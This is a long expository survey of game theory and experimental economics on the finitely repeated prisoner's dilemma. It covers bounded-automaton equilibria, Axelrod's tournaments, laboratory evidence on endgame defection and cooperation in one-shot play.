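A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, one of which is its starting state. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. The machine's size is its number of states, and Neyman measures a strategy's complexity by the size of the smallest machine that can carry it out. Grim trigger needs two states:

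| State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat differs in one transition, returning from state 2 to state 1 if the partner cooperates. Always defecting needs only one state.

A player who wants to cooperate conditionally and defect only in round T needs a machine with T states, one for each of the first T − 1 rounds and one for defecting. If a machine has fewer than T states and one of them prescribes defection, at most T − 2 prescribe cooperation, so it must enter some cooperative state twice during T − 1 rounds of mutual cooperation. Since the partner keeps making the same move, the machine then repeats the same cycle of cooperative states for as long as the partner cooperates, and it cooperates in round T as well.

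Suppose both players must use machines with at least two states but fewer than T. In the standard example, with payoffs rescaled as before, two grim-trigger machines are in equilibrium. A player can start defecting no later than round T − 1, and doing so then earns her 2 in that round and 0 in the last, no more than she would get by cooperating in both. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that backward induction fails here because its intermediate steps use strategies that neither player can carry out. Both players always defecting is still an equilibrium.

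Tit-for-tat requires a tighter limit on the number of states than grim trigger does, because it forgives. In a ten-round match, a five-state machine that defects in every fifth round earns 10.5 against tit-for-tat, while steady cooperation earns 10. The machine has too few states to count ten rounds, but its second defection falls in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. Against grim trigger, its first defection would end cooperation halfway through the match.

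Cooperation can be sustained even if only one player is limited. Suppose Row can use at most 97 states in a match of 100 rounds and Column can use any strategy. Row plays grim trigger, and Column cooperates through round 99 as long as Row does, then defects in round 100. Column earns 101, the most anyone can earn against grim trigger, and Row earns 98.5. To do better, Row would have to start defecting in round 98, 99 or 100, and she doesn't have enough states to count that far.

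### Keeping a large machine busy

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) covers much larger machines. For any positive whole number k, once the number of rounds T is large enough, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k points a round, provided the limits on both players' machine sizes lie between T^(1/k) and T^k. Steady cooperation gives 3 points a round. Players may choose their machines at random. If 1,000 rounds are enough for k = 3, the limits can be anywhere from ten states to a billion, and each player can average more than 2⅔ points a round.

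A machine with a billion states could easily count 1,000 rounds, so the equilibrium has to occupy its states with another task. *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* describes a method called the business card game. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, which the other must memorise. The players then cooperate for a while, prove that they still remember each other's sequences, and repeat this until the match ends. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the match.

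Rough arithmetic shows how this uses up the states. Suppose T is 1,000, each machine may have a million states, and the opening sequence is 13 moves long. A machine must be able to handle all 8,192 possible sequences, which leaves about 120 states for each. This is enough for a loop of 121 rounds, in which the players cooperate for 108 rounds and repeat each other's sequences for 13. If the moves in those 13 rounds look random, each player averages about 0.96 a round on the rescaled payoffs. To defect only in round 1,000, a machine would have to count the loops while still storing the partner's sequence, which takes hundreds of extra states for every sequence.

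A player could free some states by giving up on a few sequences, then use those states to count to the end of the match for one other sequence. But she would then be more likely to meet a sequence she couldn't repeat, and lose most of the match, than to meet the one that let her gain a single point. A complete construction must also make every opening sequence equally profitable, or players would choose the best one instead of choosing at random.

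Neyman extended the result to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). If both limits on machine size are at least as large as the number of rounds, and at least one of them grows more slowly than exponentially with that number, then the equilibrium payoffs converge to the full set of feasible, individually rational payoffs as the match gets longer. This is the same set as in the endless game. According to his survey, in the prisoner's dilemma the smaller limit need only grow without bound and more slowly than exponentially, while the larger can be any size.

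Larger machines have more of an advantage in games where punishing a partner requires unpredictable moves. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a machine large enough to predict a smaller one's moves can win nearly every round. But Neyman's survey reports Ben-Porath's theorem that, in a long match, the larger machine gains almost nothing from its size unless it is exponentially larger. This advantage never matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because the harshest punishment is always defecting, which takes one state.

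### How large is too large?

*Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) gives two 1994 results by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis on how large machines must be before cooperation fails. If both machines can have at least 2^(T−1) states, the players defect in every round of every equilibrium. If at least one has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), a long enough match has an equilibrium in which both average more than 3 − ε points.

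The first number is just large enough to make the limit irrelevant. Over the first T − 1 rounds, a player could be choosing a move after any of 2^(T−1) − 1 histories of the partner's moves. A machine can have one state for each history and one more for defecting in round T, so it can make any move after any history until the last round.

The second number is much smaller. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.0076. In a match of 10,000 rounds, the formula allows about 6 × 10²² states, while the result that rules out cooperation requires 2^9,999 states. At 1,000 rounds, the formula allows only about 190 states, fewer than a machine needs to count the rounds.

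All these limits look larger than they are because they are counted in states, and a computer with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. A billion states, the upper limit in the example for Neyman's 1985 theorem, requires only 30 bits. Recording the partner's moves in a match of 1,000 rounds takes 2^999 states, but that is only 999 bits, or about 125 bytes. Any phone has far more memory than that, so the memory limits of ordinary computers are too loose to sustain cooperation in matches of this length.

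### Paying for memory and time

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) allows large machines but reduces a player's payoff for using them. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, −3 and −5. Each machine receives the partner's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. A player who wants to cooperate until the last round and then defect must track the round number, and any use of memory reduces the player's payoff by at least α.

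Defecting in the last of N rounds gains 2 points, which are worth 2δ^N after discounting. Suppose a player loses α points for using the memory needed to count rounds. If α is at least 2δ^N, N is more than 2 and δ is between 0.5 and 1, tit-for-tat by both players is an equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, the gain is worth about 0.02 points in a match of 44 rounds and 0.00005 in one of 100, so for any positive α, counting lowers a player's score if the match is long enough. Halpern and Pass point out that such deductions can justify near-best replies, because a player who loses points by switching strategies has a reason to ignore a small gain.

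The result depends heavily on discounting. Without it, the last defection is worth 2 points in a match of any length, so the penalty for memory must be at least 2 points. The result also depends on what counts as memory. In Neyman's definition, tit-for-tat has two states. Against another tit-for-tat player, a player penalised for each state would do better to drop the one that defects, because she would earn just as much by always cooperating and avoid a penalty. But then her partner could safely exploit her, so cooperation breaks down even in an endless game. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that the full folk theorem holds for endless games if players are penalised for memory and can use randomising machines.

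Thinking can also take time. In Mor and Rosenschein's *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a match lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and each comparison takes a player one tick. Grim trigger needs one comparison per tick, to check the partner's last move. A player who wants to defect only at the end must also compare a counter with the match length. That comparison makes her miss a tick, and her partner responds by defecting from then on. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium as long as the payoff from mutual cooperation is above 0. This works only if checking a counter takes as long as playing a round. If moves are a second apart, a program that checks its counter in a microsecond can do so without missing a move.

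### Elaborate play, mistakes and a visible clock

Halpern and Pass doubt that the equilibria for large machines explain why people cooperate, because the strategies are so complex. People in a long match don't usually open with random moves and then repeat them back to each other. The equilibrium with two grim-trigger machines is simpler, but it only works if the players can't count to T, and most people can when T is 100.

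Mor and Rosenschein object that a pattern designed to exhaust a machine's memory will collapse if there is any noise. If each player's move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the players have only about a 9 percent chance of finishing the first 121-round loop without a mistake. Grim trigger is just as fragile, but players can replace it with a more forgiving strategy. Forgiving mistakes is harder in a memory test, because a player who expects forgiveness can remember less and use the spare states to count rounds.

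Neyman's survey mentions machines whose moves depend on the round number as well as on their state. If players can use such machines, they defect in every round of every equilibrium, however few states the machines have. A machine of this kind needs only two states to cooperate conditionally until round T − 1 and defect in round T. The earlier proof about Nash equilibria applies again, because whoever cooperates last can add an instruction to defect from that round on without adding any states.

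Software agents often receive the round number as part of their input or can store it in a variable, so limited memory gives them no reason to cooperate near a known end. Whether language models reason backward from that end is a separate question.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A computer tournament restricts strategies in another way, by including only those that people submit. In Robert Axelrod's first tournament, in 1980, 14 programs played matches of exactly 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport won with tit-for-tat, which needs only two states.

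Each match had a known length of 200 rounds, and the programs could count them. A program that copied tit-for-tat for 199 rounds and then defected would have done at least as well as tit-for-tat against every opponent, and better against any that cooperated in round 199. The first 199 rounds would have been the same, but against an opponent that had just cooperated, tit-for-tat would cooperate in the last round, while the copy would defect and earn 5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Tit-for-tat could win only because nobody submitted that program. If someone had, a program that began defecting in round 199 could have exploited it.

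Two tit-for-tat programs earn 600 points each over 200 rounds, and a program that defected only in the last round would have earned just 602 against tit-for-tat. As in other matches that are cut off, the payoffs are close to those of an endless match, but the incentives differ. Axelrod gave his second tournament a random ending, so no program could save its defection for the last round, and tit-for-tat won again.

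Axelrod also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which successful programs became more common from one generation to the next, and cooperation did well. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes this success to the restricted set of strategies. The restriction changed the game's equilibria so that there was a continuum of equilibria with pure cooperation and none with pure defection.

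If several programs on the menu never defect first, they all cooperate with each other and earn the same, so a population can contain them in any proportions. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whenever the menu includes a program that always defects, because no program can earn more than 0 against it on the rescaled payoffs. If the menu leaves out that program and its equivalents, the equilibrium disappears.

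Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game, in which both players always defect. Other programs exploited cooperation until it died out, but this could take a long time. Some populations seemed to settle while partial cooperation flourished for long periods.

A simple calculation suggests why the decline can be so slow. Suppose almost everyone plays grim trigger, one player in a thousand defects only in the last round, and each type multiplies in proportion to its average score. In a match of ten rounds, the defectors at first score 32 points and the others 30, and the defectors need about 110 generations to become half the population. In a match of 100 rounds, the scores are at first 302 and 300, and the defectors need about 1,100 generations. By then the population has lost cooperation only in the last round, and players who stop cooperating a round earlier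 still have to spread in the same way.

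## What people do as the fixed number of rounds grows

In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The pair cooperated in some rounds, although backward induction predicts defection in every round. One match can't show whether people would defect earlier once they understood the game better. Testing that requires subjects to play the whole match repeatedly, with a new partner each time.

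In a 1986 study by Selten and Stoecker, subjects played 25 matches of ten rounds each. In the first five matches, 18 percent of play followed a pattern in which both players cooperated until one defected, and both then defected to the end. In the last five matches, 96 percent did. The round in which subjects intended to defect also became earlier, falling from an average of 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. By contrast, Andreoni and Miller, whose subjects played 20 matches of ten rounds, found in 1993 that defection came later with experience. The first defection in a pair came at round 1.5 on average in the first match and at round 5.5 in the last.

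The two figures measure different things, although they seem to show one group learning backward induction and the other unlearning it. Selten and Stoecker estimated when subjects meant to defect, partly from their written comments, and for a set of subjects that changed from match to match. Andreoni and Miller recorded when subjects defected.

### Five experiments on one scale

Embrey and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by re-analysing the original data from five experiments with a known end: those by Andreoni and Miller, Dal Bó, Friedman and Oprea, Cooper and colleagues (1996), and Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006). The experiments covered 340 subjects and matches of two to ten rounds. Each row below is one combination of match length and payoffs, and the last two columns give the percentage of subjects who cooperated in their first match and in their last.

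| Rounds | g | ℓ | Matches played | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 5–9 | 18 → 14 | 10 → 11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 8–10 | 32 → 13 | 17 → 5 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 5–9 | 44 → 32 | 25 → 8 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 8–10 | 37 → 34 | 20 → 12 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8 | 43 → 67 | 23 → 3 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8 | 43 → 63 | 30 → 3 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 8 | 43 → 73 | 37 → 3 |
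| 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8 | 50 → 87 | 30 → 23 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 20 | 61 → 93 | 22 → 7 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 20 | 36 → 86 | 14 → 0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2 | 60 → 67 | 20 → 27 |

As subjects gained experience, first-round cooperation fell in every match of two or four rounds and rose in every match of eight or ten. Last-round cooperation usually fell, whatever the length. In longer matches, the same subjects can therefore learn to cooperate at the start and defect at the end, so average cooperation across all rounds may rise or fall.

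### What an extra round is worth

Researchers have often attributed the greater cooperation in longer matches to the difficulty of reasoning backward through more rounds. Embrey and colleagues point out that an extra round also makes cooperation more valuable. Two conditional cooperators earn another point from it, while the risk stays the same because a partner who always defects can exploit a conditional cooperator only once, however long the match is.

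The required-belief index captures this trade-off for a fixed horizon as it does for a random ending. The only payoff that changes is the total for two grim-trigger players, who each earn T in a match of T rounds instead of an expected 1/(1 − δ). Putting T into the earlier formula gives

p = ℓ / ((T − 1) + ℓ − g).

In the standard example, the index is 0.2 for four rounds, 0.06 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. A low value means that a player needs little confidence in her partner to do better with grim trigger than by defecting throughout. Grim trigger is still not an equilibrium, since defecting in the last round would earn more.

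In the pooled data, each extra round raised first-round cooperation by about three percentage points. When Embrey and colleagues added the index to the statistical model, the effect shrank to one point per round and was no longer significant. This evidence is weak because experiments with longer matches also tended to have a lower index, which made the two effects hard to separate.

They therefore ran a new experiment with 212 subjects at New York University, using two sets of payoffs and matches of four or eight rounds. In both games, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the difficult game, a player who defected on a cooperator got 87 and the cooperator got 5, so g = 36/12 = 3 and ℓ = 34/12, or about 2.83. In the easy game, these payoffs were 63 and 22, so g = 1 and ℓ is about 1.42. (One passage of the paper gives g as 2.5 for the difficult game, but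 the payoffs imply 3.) Each subject played 20 or 30 matches of the same game and length. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in matches 1–15 and in the later matches.

| Game | Rounds | Required-belief index | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 2.83/(3 + 2.83 − 3) = 1 | 29 → 20 | 4 → 3 |
| Difficult | 8 | 2.83/(7 + 2.83 − 3) = 0.41 | 49 → 57 | 8 → 4 |
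| Easy | 4 | 1.42/(3 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.41 | 49 → 45 | 10 → 4 |
| Easy | 8 | 1.42/(7 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.19 | 80 → 88 | 9 → 3 |

Few subjects cooperated in the four-round difficult game, where even a player certain that her partner will use grim trigger gains nothing by using it too, since she earns 4 either way. In the eight-round easy game, she needs only a one-in-five chance of a cooperative partner for grim trigger to be worth using, and most subjects cooperated.

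The important comparison is between the two middle rows, where Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that make the index identical, although players of the difficult game have to reason back through eight rounds rather than four. In the first 15 matches, 49 percent of subjects opened with cooperation in both games, which suggests that the extra reasoning does not itself encourage cooperation. Doubling the length without changing the payoffs raised the rate by 20 percentage points in the difficult game and 31 in the easy one. Length therefore seems to increase cooperation mainly by making it worth more.

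In the later matches, a 12-point gap opened in favour of the longer game. It was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A longer chain of reasoning could cause such a gap, but so could expecting defection at the end of the match. If subjects expect everyone to defect in the last round, they have one fewer round in which to benefit from cooperation. Replacing T with T − 1 raises the index to 0.49 in the eight-round difficult game and 0.59 in the four-round easy game. If they expect defection in the last two rounds, the figures are 0.59 and 1. The same amount of endgame defection therefore harms cooperation more in shorter matches.

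The older experiments fit the index less well. It is 0.57 and 0.44 for the two eight-round games with ℓ = 4, and about a third for the four-round games. Subjects should therefore have cooperated more in the four-round games, but in their last match, about twice as many cooperated in the first round of the eight-round games as in that of the four-round games. The experiments took place in different laboratories, and the subjects in the eight-round games also played easier games in the same session, which may have made them more trusting. Still, the value of cooperating may not explain the whole effect of length.

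The length of a match may also affect who chooses to play it. When Schneider and Weber (2013) let subjects choose the length of their matches, conditional cooperators were more likely to commit to long ones. Subjects cooperated more in longer matches even when the experimenters set the length, and more still when they had chosen it themselves. Outside the laboratory, long relationships may therefore be cooperative partly because conditional cooperators are more willing to enter them.

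### Learning to cooperate early and defect late

Most subjects end up using threshold strategies, in which they cooperate until a chosen round as long as nobody has defected, and then defect. Always defecting is the special case where the chosen round is the first, and grim trigger is the case where it falls after the match ends. A player departs from these strategies only by cooperating again after somebody has defected.

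Beginners often depart from threshold strategies, but fewer do so with experience. In the pooled experiments with at least four rounds, 52 percent of subjects played a first match that fitted some threshold strategy, and 79 percent played a last match that did. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60 to 85 percent. By the last match, it was 94 percent in both four-round treatments but only 65 percent in the eight-round difficult game.

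This change can make people look more cooperative when their intentions haven't changed. Suppose a subject plans to cooperate through round 4 and defect from round 5, but at first she often defects in round 1 or 2 by mistake or as an experiment. As these early defections become rarer, her first defection comes later on average, and her last cooperation comes earlier because she stops trying to revive cooperation after it has broken down. Anyone who looks only at first defections will conclude that she has become more patient.

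A second kind of learning works against cooperation. A player whose partners tend to defect from round 5 does best to defect from round 4. If enough players adjust this way, defection will start earlier, as it does in backward induction, but over many matches instead of in one chain of reasoning. A player who has been defecting early can also learn to defect later, if she finds that her partners are willing to cooperate for longer.

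In the eight-round easy game, the average round of first defection rose from 3.7 in the first match to 5.1 in the thirtieth because fewer matches broke down at the very start. This rise resembles Andreoni and Miller's result, but among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, first defections came earlier as the session went on. Leaving aside round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved earlier by about one round every ten matches.

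Conclusions about the effect of experience can depend on how many matches the experimenter runs. Averaged over all eight rounds of that game, cooperation was 48 percent in the first match, 61 percent in the eighth and 52 percent in the thirtieth. An experimenter who stopped after eight matches would have inferred that experience increases cooperation, but the decline from match 8 to match 30 suggests the opposite. Embrey and colleagues found the same two tendencies in Andreoni and Miller's data, where last-round cooperation fell quickly while cooperation in earlier rounds was still rising.

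Conversations between teammates suggest why the unravelling is slow. Kagel and McGee (2016) compared individuals with two-person teams, who discussed each move before making it. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. They took one step of the induction at a time, taking the next only after more experience. Teams defected earlier than individuals, though neither gave up cooperation entirely.

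Unclear feedback slows learning further. Bereby-Meyer and Roth added chance to the payoffs while keeping their averages the same. This made their subjects slower to learn both to cooperate in the early rounds and to defect in the late ones.

### Would cooperation disappear after enough matches?

Thirty matches were too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues simulated a thousand. In their model, each subject has beliefs about partners' strategies, revises them after every match, and usually picks a strategy that does well against those beliefs. Subjects can choose any threshold strategy, tit-for-tat, or a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. They can also make mistakes in carrying out their choice, but less often with experience. The researchers fitted the model to each person separately, then simulated 100,000 sessions for each treatment, drawing groups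 from the fitted subjects.

In the eight-round easy game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. But by match 1,000 of the simulation, cooperation was 20 percent in round 4, 9 percent in round 5 and 1 percent in round 8. It was still falling slowly in most rounds, though the simulation can't show whether it would ever reach zero. In the other three treatments, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10 percent.

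The payoffs explained this difference better than differences between the subjects did. When Embrey and colleagues gave simulated subjects from the eight-round easy game the payoffs of the difficult one, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches. In the easy game, choosing a slightly wrong threshold lowers a subject's payoff only slightly, so there is little incentive to change it. The most profitable threshold moved from round 7 or 8 in the first match to round 5 or 6 in the thirtieth. In the difficult game, always defecting was the most profitable strategy from the start.

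These results extrapolate far beyond the data. The simulation runs more than 30 times as long as the experiment, and for an eight-round game, the model's 15 parameters per person are estimated from at most 240 choices. Mao and colleagues (2017) observed longer-run behaviour directly. They recruited 94 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. First defections came earlier with experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them a good deal.

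Persistent cooperators on this scale give everyone else a reason to cooperate. If 40 percent of partners play grim trigger, the simple bound from the reputation model implies that self-interested players in the standard example will cooperate whenever six or more rounds remain. In the simulations, though, removing the most cooperative subjects sped up the decline only a little. The two findings are hard to compare because the simulated subjects came from a student experiment with at most 30 matches, which left less time to discover who would keep cooperating regardless.

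Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model by sometimes replacing the partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Subjects cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was one half, and least when they changed partners after every round. This supports the idea that people cooperate more if they think the partner will reciprocate, but it is less clear that they are carefully building a false reputation. Cox and colleagues (2015) had players move in turn and showed the first mover how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. Under the reputation model, this should reduce cooperation because it leaves the second mover little reputation to build, but cooperation increased.

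### Fixed and random endings of the same average length

A random-ending match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the required-belief index is the same for a fixed match of T rounds and a random-ending match that averages T rounds. If only the index mattered, subjects would cooperate in the first round equally often in both.

Dal Bó's experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that they don't. The percentages below leave out the first three matches of each treatment, when subjects were still getting used to the rules.

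| Average length | Ending | Cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | Random, δ = 0.5 | 31 |
| 2 rounds | Fixed and known | 13 |
| 4 rounds | Random, δ = 0.75 | 46 |
| 4 rounds | Fixed and known | 35 |

The contrast was sharper in the fourth round, when 35 percent of the subjects who reached it under the random ending cooperated, compared with 11 percent of those who knew it was the last. The lower figure is about the same as the 9 to 10 percent who cooperated in single-round matches. In first rounds too, cooperation depended on whether the ending was random or known, not only on the expected number of rounds.

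The lost last round may again explain much of this. In a match known to last two rounds, if nobody will cooperate in round 2, cooperating in round 1 earns nothing later. A four-round match still has three useful rounds, and the gap between fixed and random endings was smaller there, at 12 points instead of 18. By this reasoning, the gap should be smaller still in long matches. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found some evidence that subjects foresee the endgame. When asked what their partners would do, players were generally accurate and expected different behaviour under the two kinds of ending.

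Normann and Wallace had every group play 22 rounds before the rules for ending the match began to differ. They found no significant difference in overall cooperation between a known end, an unknown end and random endings. With that many rounds, the index is close to zero in the standard example, and losing a few rounds at the end barely changes it. The result is what one would expect if the ending matters less as the match gets longer, though a null result from one experiment doesn't prove that the endings are equivalent.

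### When players can react within seconds

Experimenters can also increase the number of rounds by dividing a fixed period into shorter ones. Friedman and Oprea did this with 60-second matches. When subjects chose only once, hardly anyone cooperated. When they chose eight times, they cooperated less than half as much as when they could change their moves at any time. In most of these continuous games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent.

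The extra moves didn't raise the total at stake, but they gave a defector less time to exploit a partner before the partner responded. The required-belief index also falls, because it depends on the number of rounds, not on their length or the money involved in each. In the standard example, it falls from 0.08 with eight rounds to less than 0.01 with sixty.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, combined this method with Dal Bó's comparison of endings. Their subjects, mostly students in Bologna, could change their moves about six times a second in a game with g = 1 and ℓ = 2. Matches lasted 20 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, and everyone played 23 of them with different partners. Here is the mean percentage of time that subjects spent cooperating, with the median in brackets:

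| Length | Fixed and known end | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63 (79) | 52 (47) |
| 60 seconds | 66 (84) | 67 (85) |

In short matches, people cooperated more when they knew which round would be the last, the reverse of Dal Bó's result. In long matches, knowing the last round made no difference to average cooperation.

With experience, players also began defecting later in the match, whereas in the eight-round games they began defecting earlier. In 60-second matches, pairs who had been cooperating stopped an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six matches and 7.1 seconds before the end in their last five. In 20-second matches, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that without a clear last round, players have no fixed point from which to reason backward, and that a player who defects slightly before her partner gains very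 little if he reacts quickly. Subjects got faster at punishing defection, but this did not explain why they defected later.

Bigoni and colleagues think a random ending reduces cooperation because it makes the benefits of cooperating harder to learn. Some random matches end within a few seconds, before a cooperator has had time to respond to a defector, so defecting earns more than cooperating in those matches. They calculated that in 20-second matches, a constant defector facing a conditional cooperator would earn an average of 0.48 points a second if the ending was random, compared with 0.14 if it was fixed. Two conditional cooperators would each earn 1 point a second in either case. Subjects in random matches therefore had weaker evidence that defecting was a poor strategy, and gave it up more slowly. In their last five matches, about 15 percent of subjects in the short random treatment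 were still using a strategy of constant defection, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the other treatments.

They tested this explanation with another treatment, in which they used the same mix of short and long matches as in the random treatment but told subjects each match's length before it began. The varied lengths alone slowed the growth of cooperation, and not knowing them in advance slowed it even more.

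The two experiments on endings are easier to reconcile if one measures length in reactions instead of seconds. Cooperators in the fixed 20-second matches took about 1.4 seconds to respond to a defector, so each match had room for about 14 reactions. In Dal Bó's four-round fixed matches, players had only two chances to respond before the known last round, and in his two-round matches they had none. Losing the last round to defection greatly reduces cooperation when that round is a quarter or half of the match. When it is a small fraction, other influences can outweigh the loss, including how easily people learn from experience.

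### Long matches that people play many times

This evidence doesn't show what would happen if people played hundred-round matches repeatedly. Before their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues found seven published studies in which subjects played a match with a known end more than once, and none of the matches had more than ten rounds. Psychologists in the 1960s often ran matches of several hundred rounds, but usually had each subject play only one. Subjects have played the most matches in experiments with short games. Mao and colleagues' players completed up to 400 matches of ten rounds, and Dal Bó and Fréchette had some subjects play as many as 77 matches that ended at random, with an average length of two or four rounds.

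A single long match can show whether people cooperate for most of it and defect near the end, but not whether their next partners would respond by defecting earlier, or how much earlier defection would eventually start, if it moved at all. Results from short matches don't settle this either. Defecting one round earlier gains a player the same amount in a long match as in a short one, but that amount is a much smaller part of her total, so she might never bother. On the other hand, people might think of the endgame as the last tenth of the match instead of the last round or two, and start defecting earlier in larger steps.

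In the eight-round easy game, defection began one round earlier for every ten matches played. At that rate, it would take about a thousand matches for defection to reach the first round of a hundred-round game. Each subject would have to make 100,000 decisions, 25 times as many as the most active players in Mao and colleagues' study made in a month.

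## What changes when two parties meet only once

In a repeated match, every move except the last can affect what happens later. In a one-shot encounter, each player moves only once, so neither can punish a defection or reward cooperation, and neither has a reputation with the other to protect. Each learns what sort of partner the other is only after making her choice, too late to use the information. Nothing follows the last round of a ten-round match either, but by then each player has seen nine of the other's moves.

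Experimenters create one-time encounters in the laboratory by keeping their subjects anonymous. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) note in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that anonymity has two separate effects. Partners can't recognise each other if they meet again, and third parties can't respond to what either of them did. If outsiders could find out what a player did, she might cooperate to improve her later dealings with them.

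### Three premises

The argument for defecting in a single round assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about, that neither player's choice affects the other's, and that nothing later depends on what they do now. If all three assumptions hold, Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, so she should defect.

Trusting the other player doesn't give Row a reason to cooperate. If he cooperates with probability x, she can expect 3x points from cooperating and 1 + 4x from defecting, so defecting always earns her 1 + x more. Her gain from defecting rises with her trust, from 1 point if she is sure he will defect to 2 points if she is sure he will cooperate.

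The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who defends cooperation in a single round has to reject one of them.

### Caring about the other player

The first premise is false for many people if the payoffs are sums of money. Suppose Row values each of Column's points at a fraction a of one of her own. If he defects, cooperating lowers her total by 1 point and raises his from 1 to 5, so she prefers to cooperate if a is more than 1/4. If he cooperates, cooperating lowers her total by 2 points and raises his from 0 to 3, so she prefers to cooperate only if a is more than 2/3. A moderately altruistic player, with a between those values, would therefore cooperate if the other player defects but defect if he cooperates.

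Most people seem to cooperate more when they expect others to. In 1993, Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which people give up money to be kind to those they think are being kind to them. In a simple version, Row feels guilty if she exploits a cooperator, which reduces her payoff from 5 points to 2. She then does better by cooperating if she thinks the other player is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, but she still defects if she thinks the chance is lower than that.

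In neither case does the dominance argument contain a mistake. It just doesn't apply to players with these preferences.

Some people cooperate even with a computer, which can't benefit from their kindness. Duffy and colleagues had people play against a computer that used the grim-trigger strategy. At δ = 0.1, when matches lasted 1.1 rounds on average, defecting was clearly the best choice, but between 10 and 26 percent of people still cooperated in the first round, online workers more often than students. Part of the cooperation in single rounds is therefore probably habit or misunderstanding.

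### How often people cooperate in single rounds

In most experiments on single rounds, each subject plays several of them with different partners, so earlier results can influence later choices. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) avoided this in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* by having each of 348 people in Santa Barbara make one choice. Defecting on a cooperator paid $7, mutual defection $2 and being exploited $1. Only the payoff from mutual cooperation varied:

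| Payoff from mutual cooperation | g | ℓ | Percentage who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| $4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 34 |
| $5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 51 |
| $6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60 |

If people cared only about money, every figure in the last column would be 0. When asked afterwards how many others had cooperated, people guessed higher numbers in the games where cooperation paid more. Within each game, cooperators also guessed higher numbers than defectors.

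Gächter, Lee and colleagues found cooperation rates in a similar range in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2024). They had 1,609 online workers each play one of eight games, and 47 to 64 percent cooperated, depending on the game. Students who played all eight games without learning any results cooperated less, at 28 to 49 percent. A quarter of the students always defected, 8 percent always cooperated, and the rest did some of each.

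David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis is best known for its evidence that people cooperate more if they can talk before they choose. A later meta-analysis, Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel measured risk as the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation as the share of the highest payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. In single rounds, risk best explained the differences in cooperation, and temptation explained almost none of them. In a post for LSE Business Review, Mengel gives the example of a television game in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one contestant steals, the other gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and contestants split surprisingly often even though the temptation is large.

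Gächter and colleagues doubt that risk matters so much. Mengel's analysis of single rounds covered 73 games, but in seven of them defecting was not always the strictly better choice. In another 30, the players' joint total was at least as high when one exploited the other as when both cooperated. In the remaining 36 games, the estimated effect of risk fell by more than four fifths and was no longer significant. In Gächter and colleagues' own experiments, the only consistent influence on cooperation was how much more players earned from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

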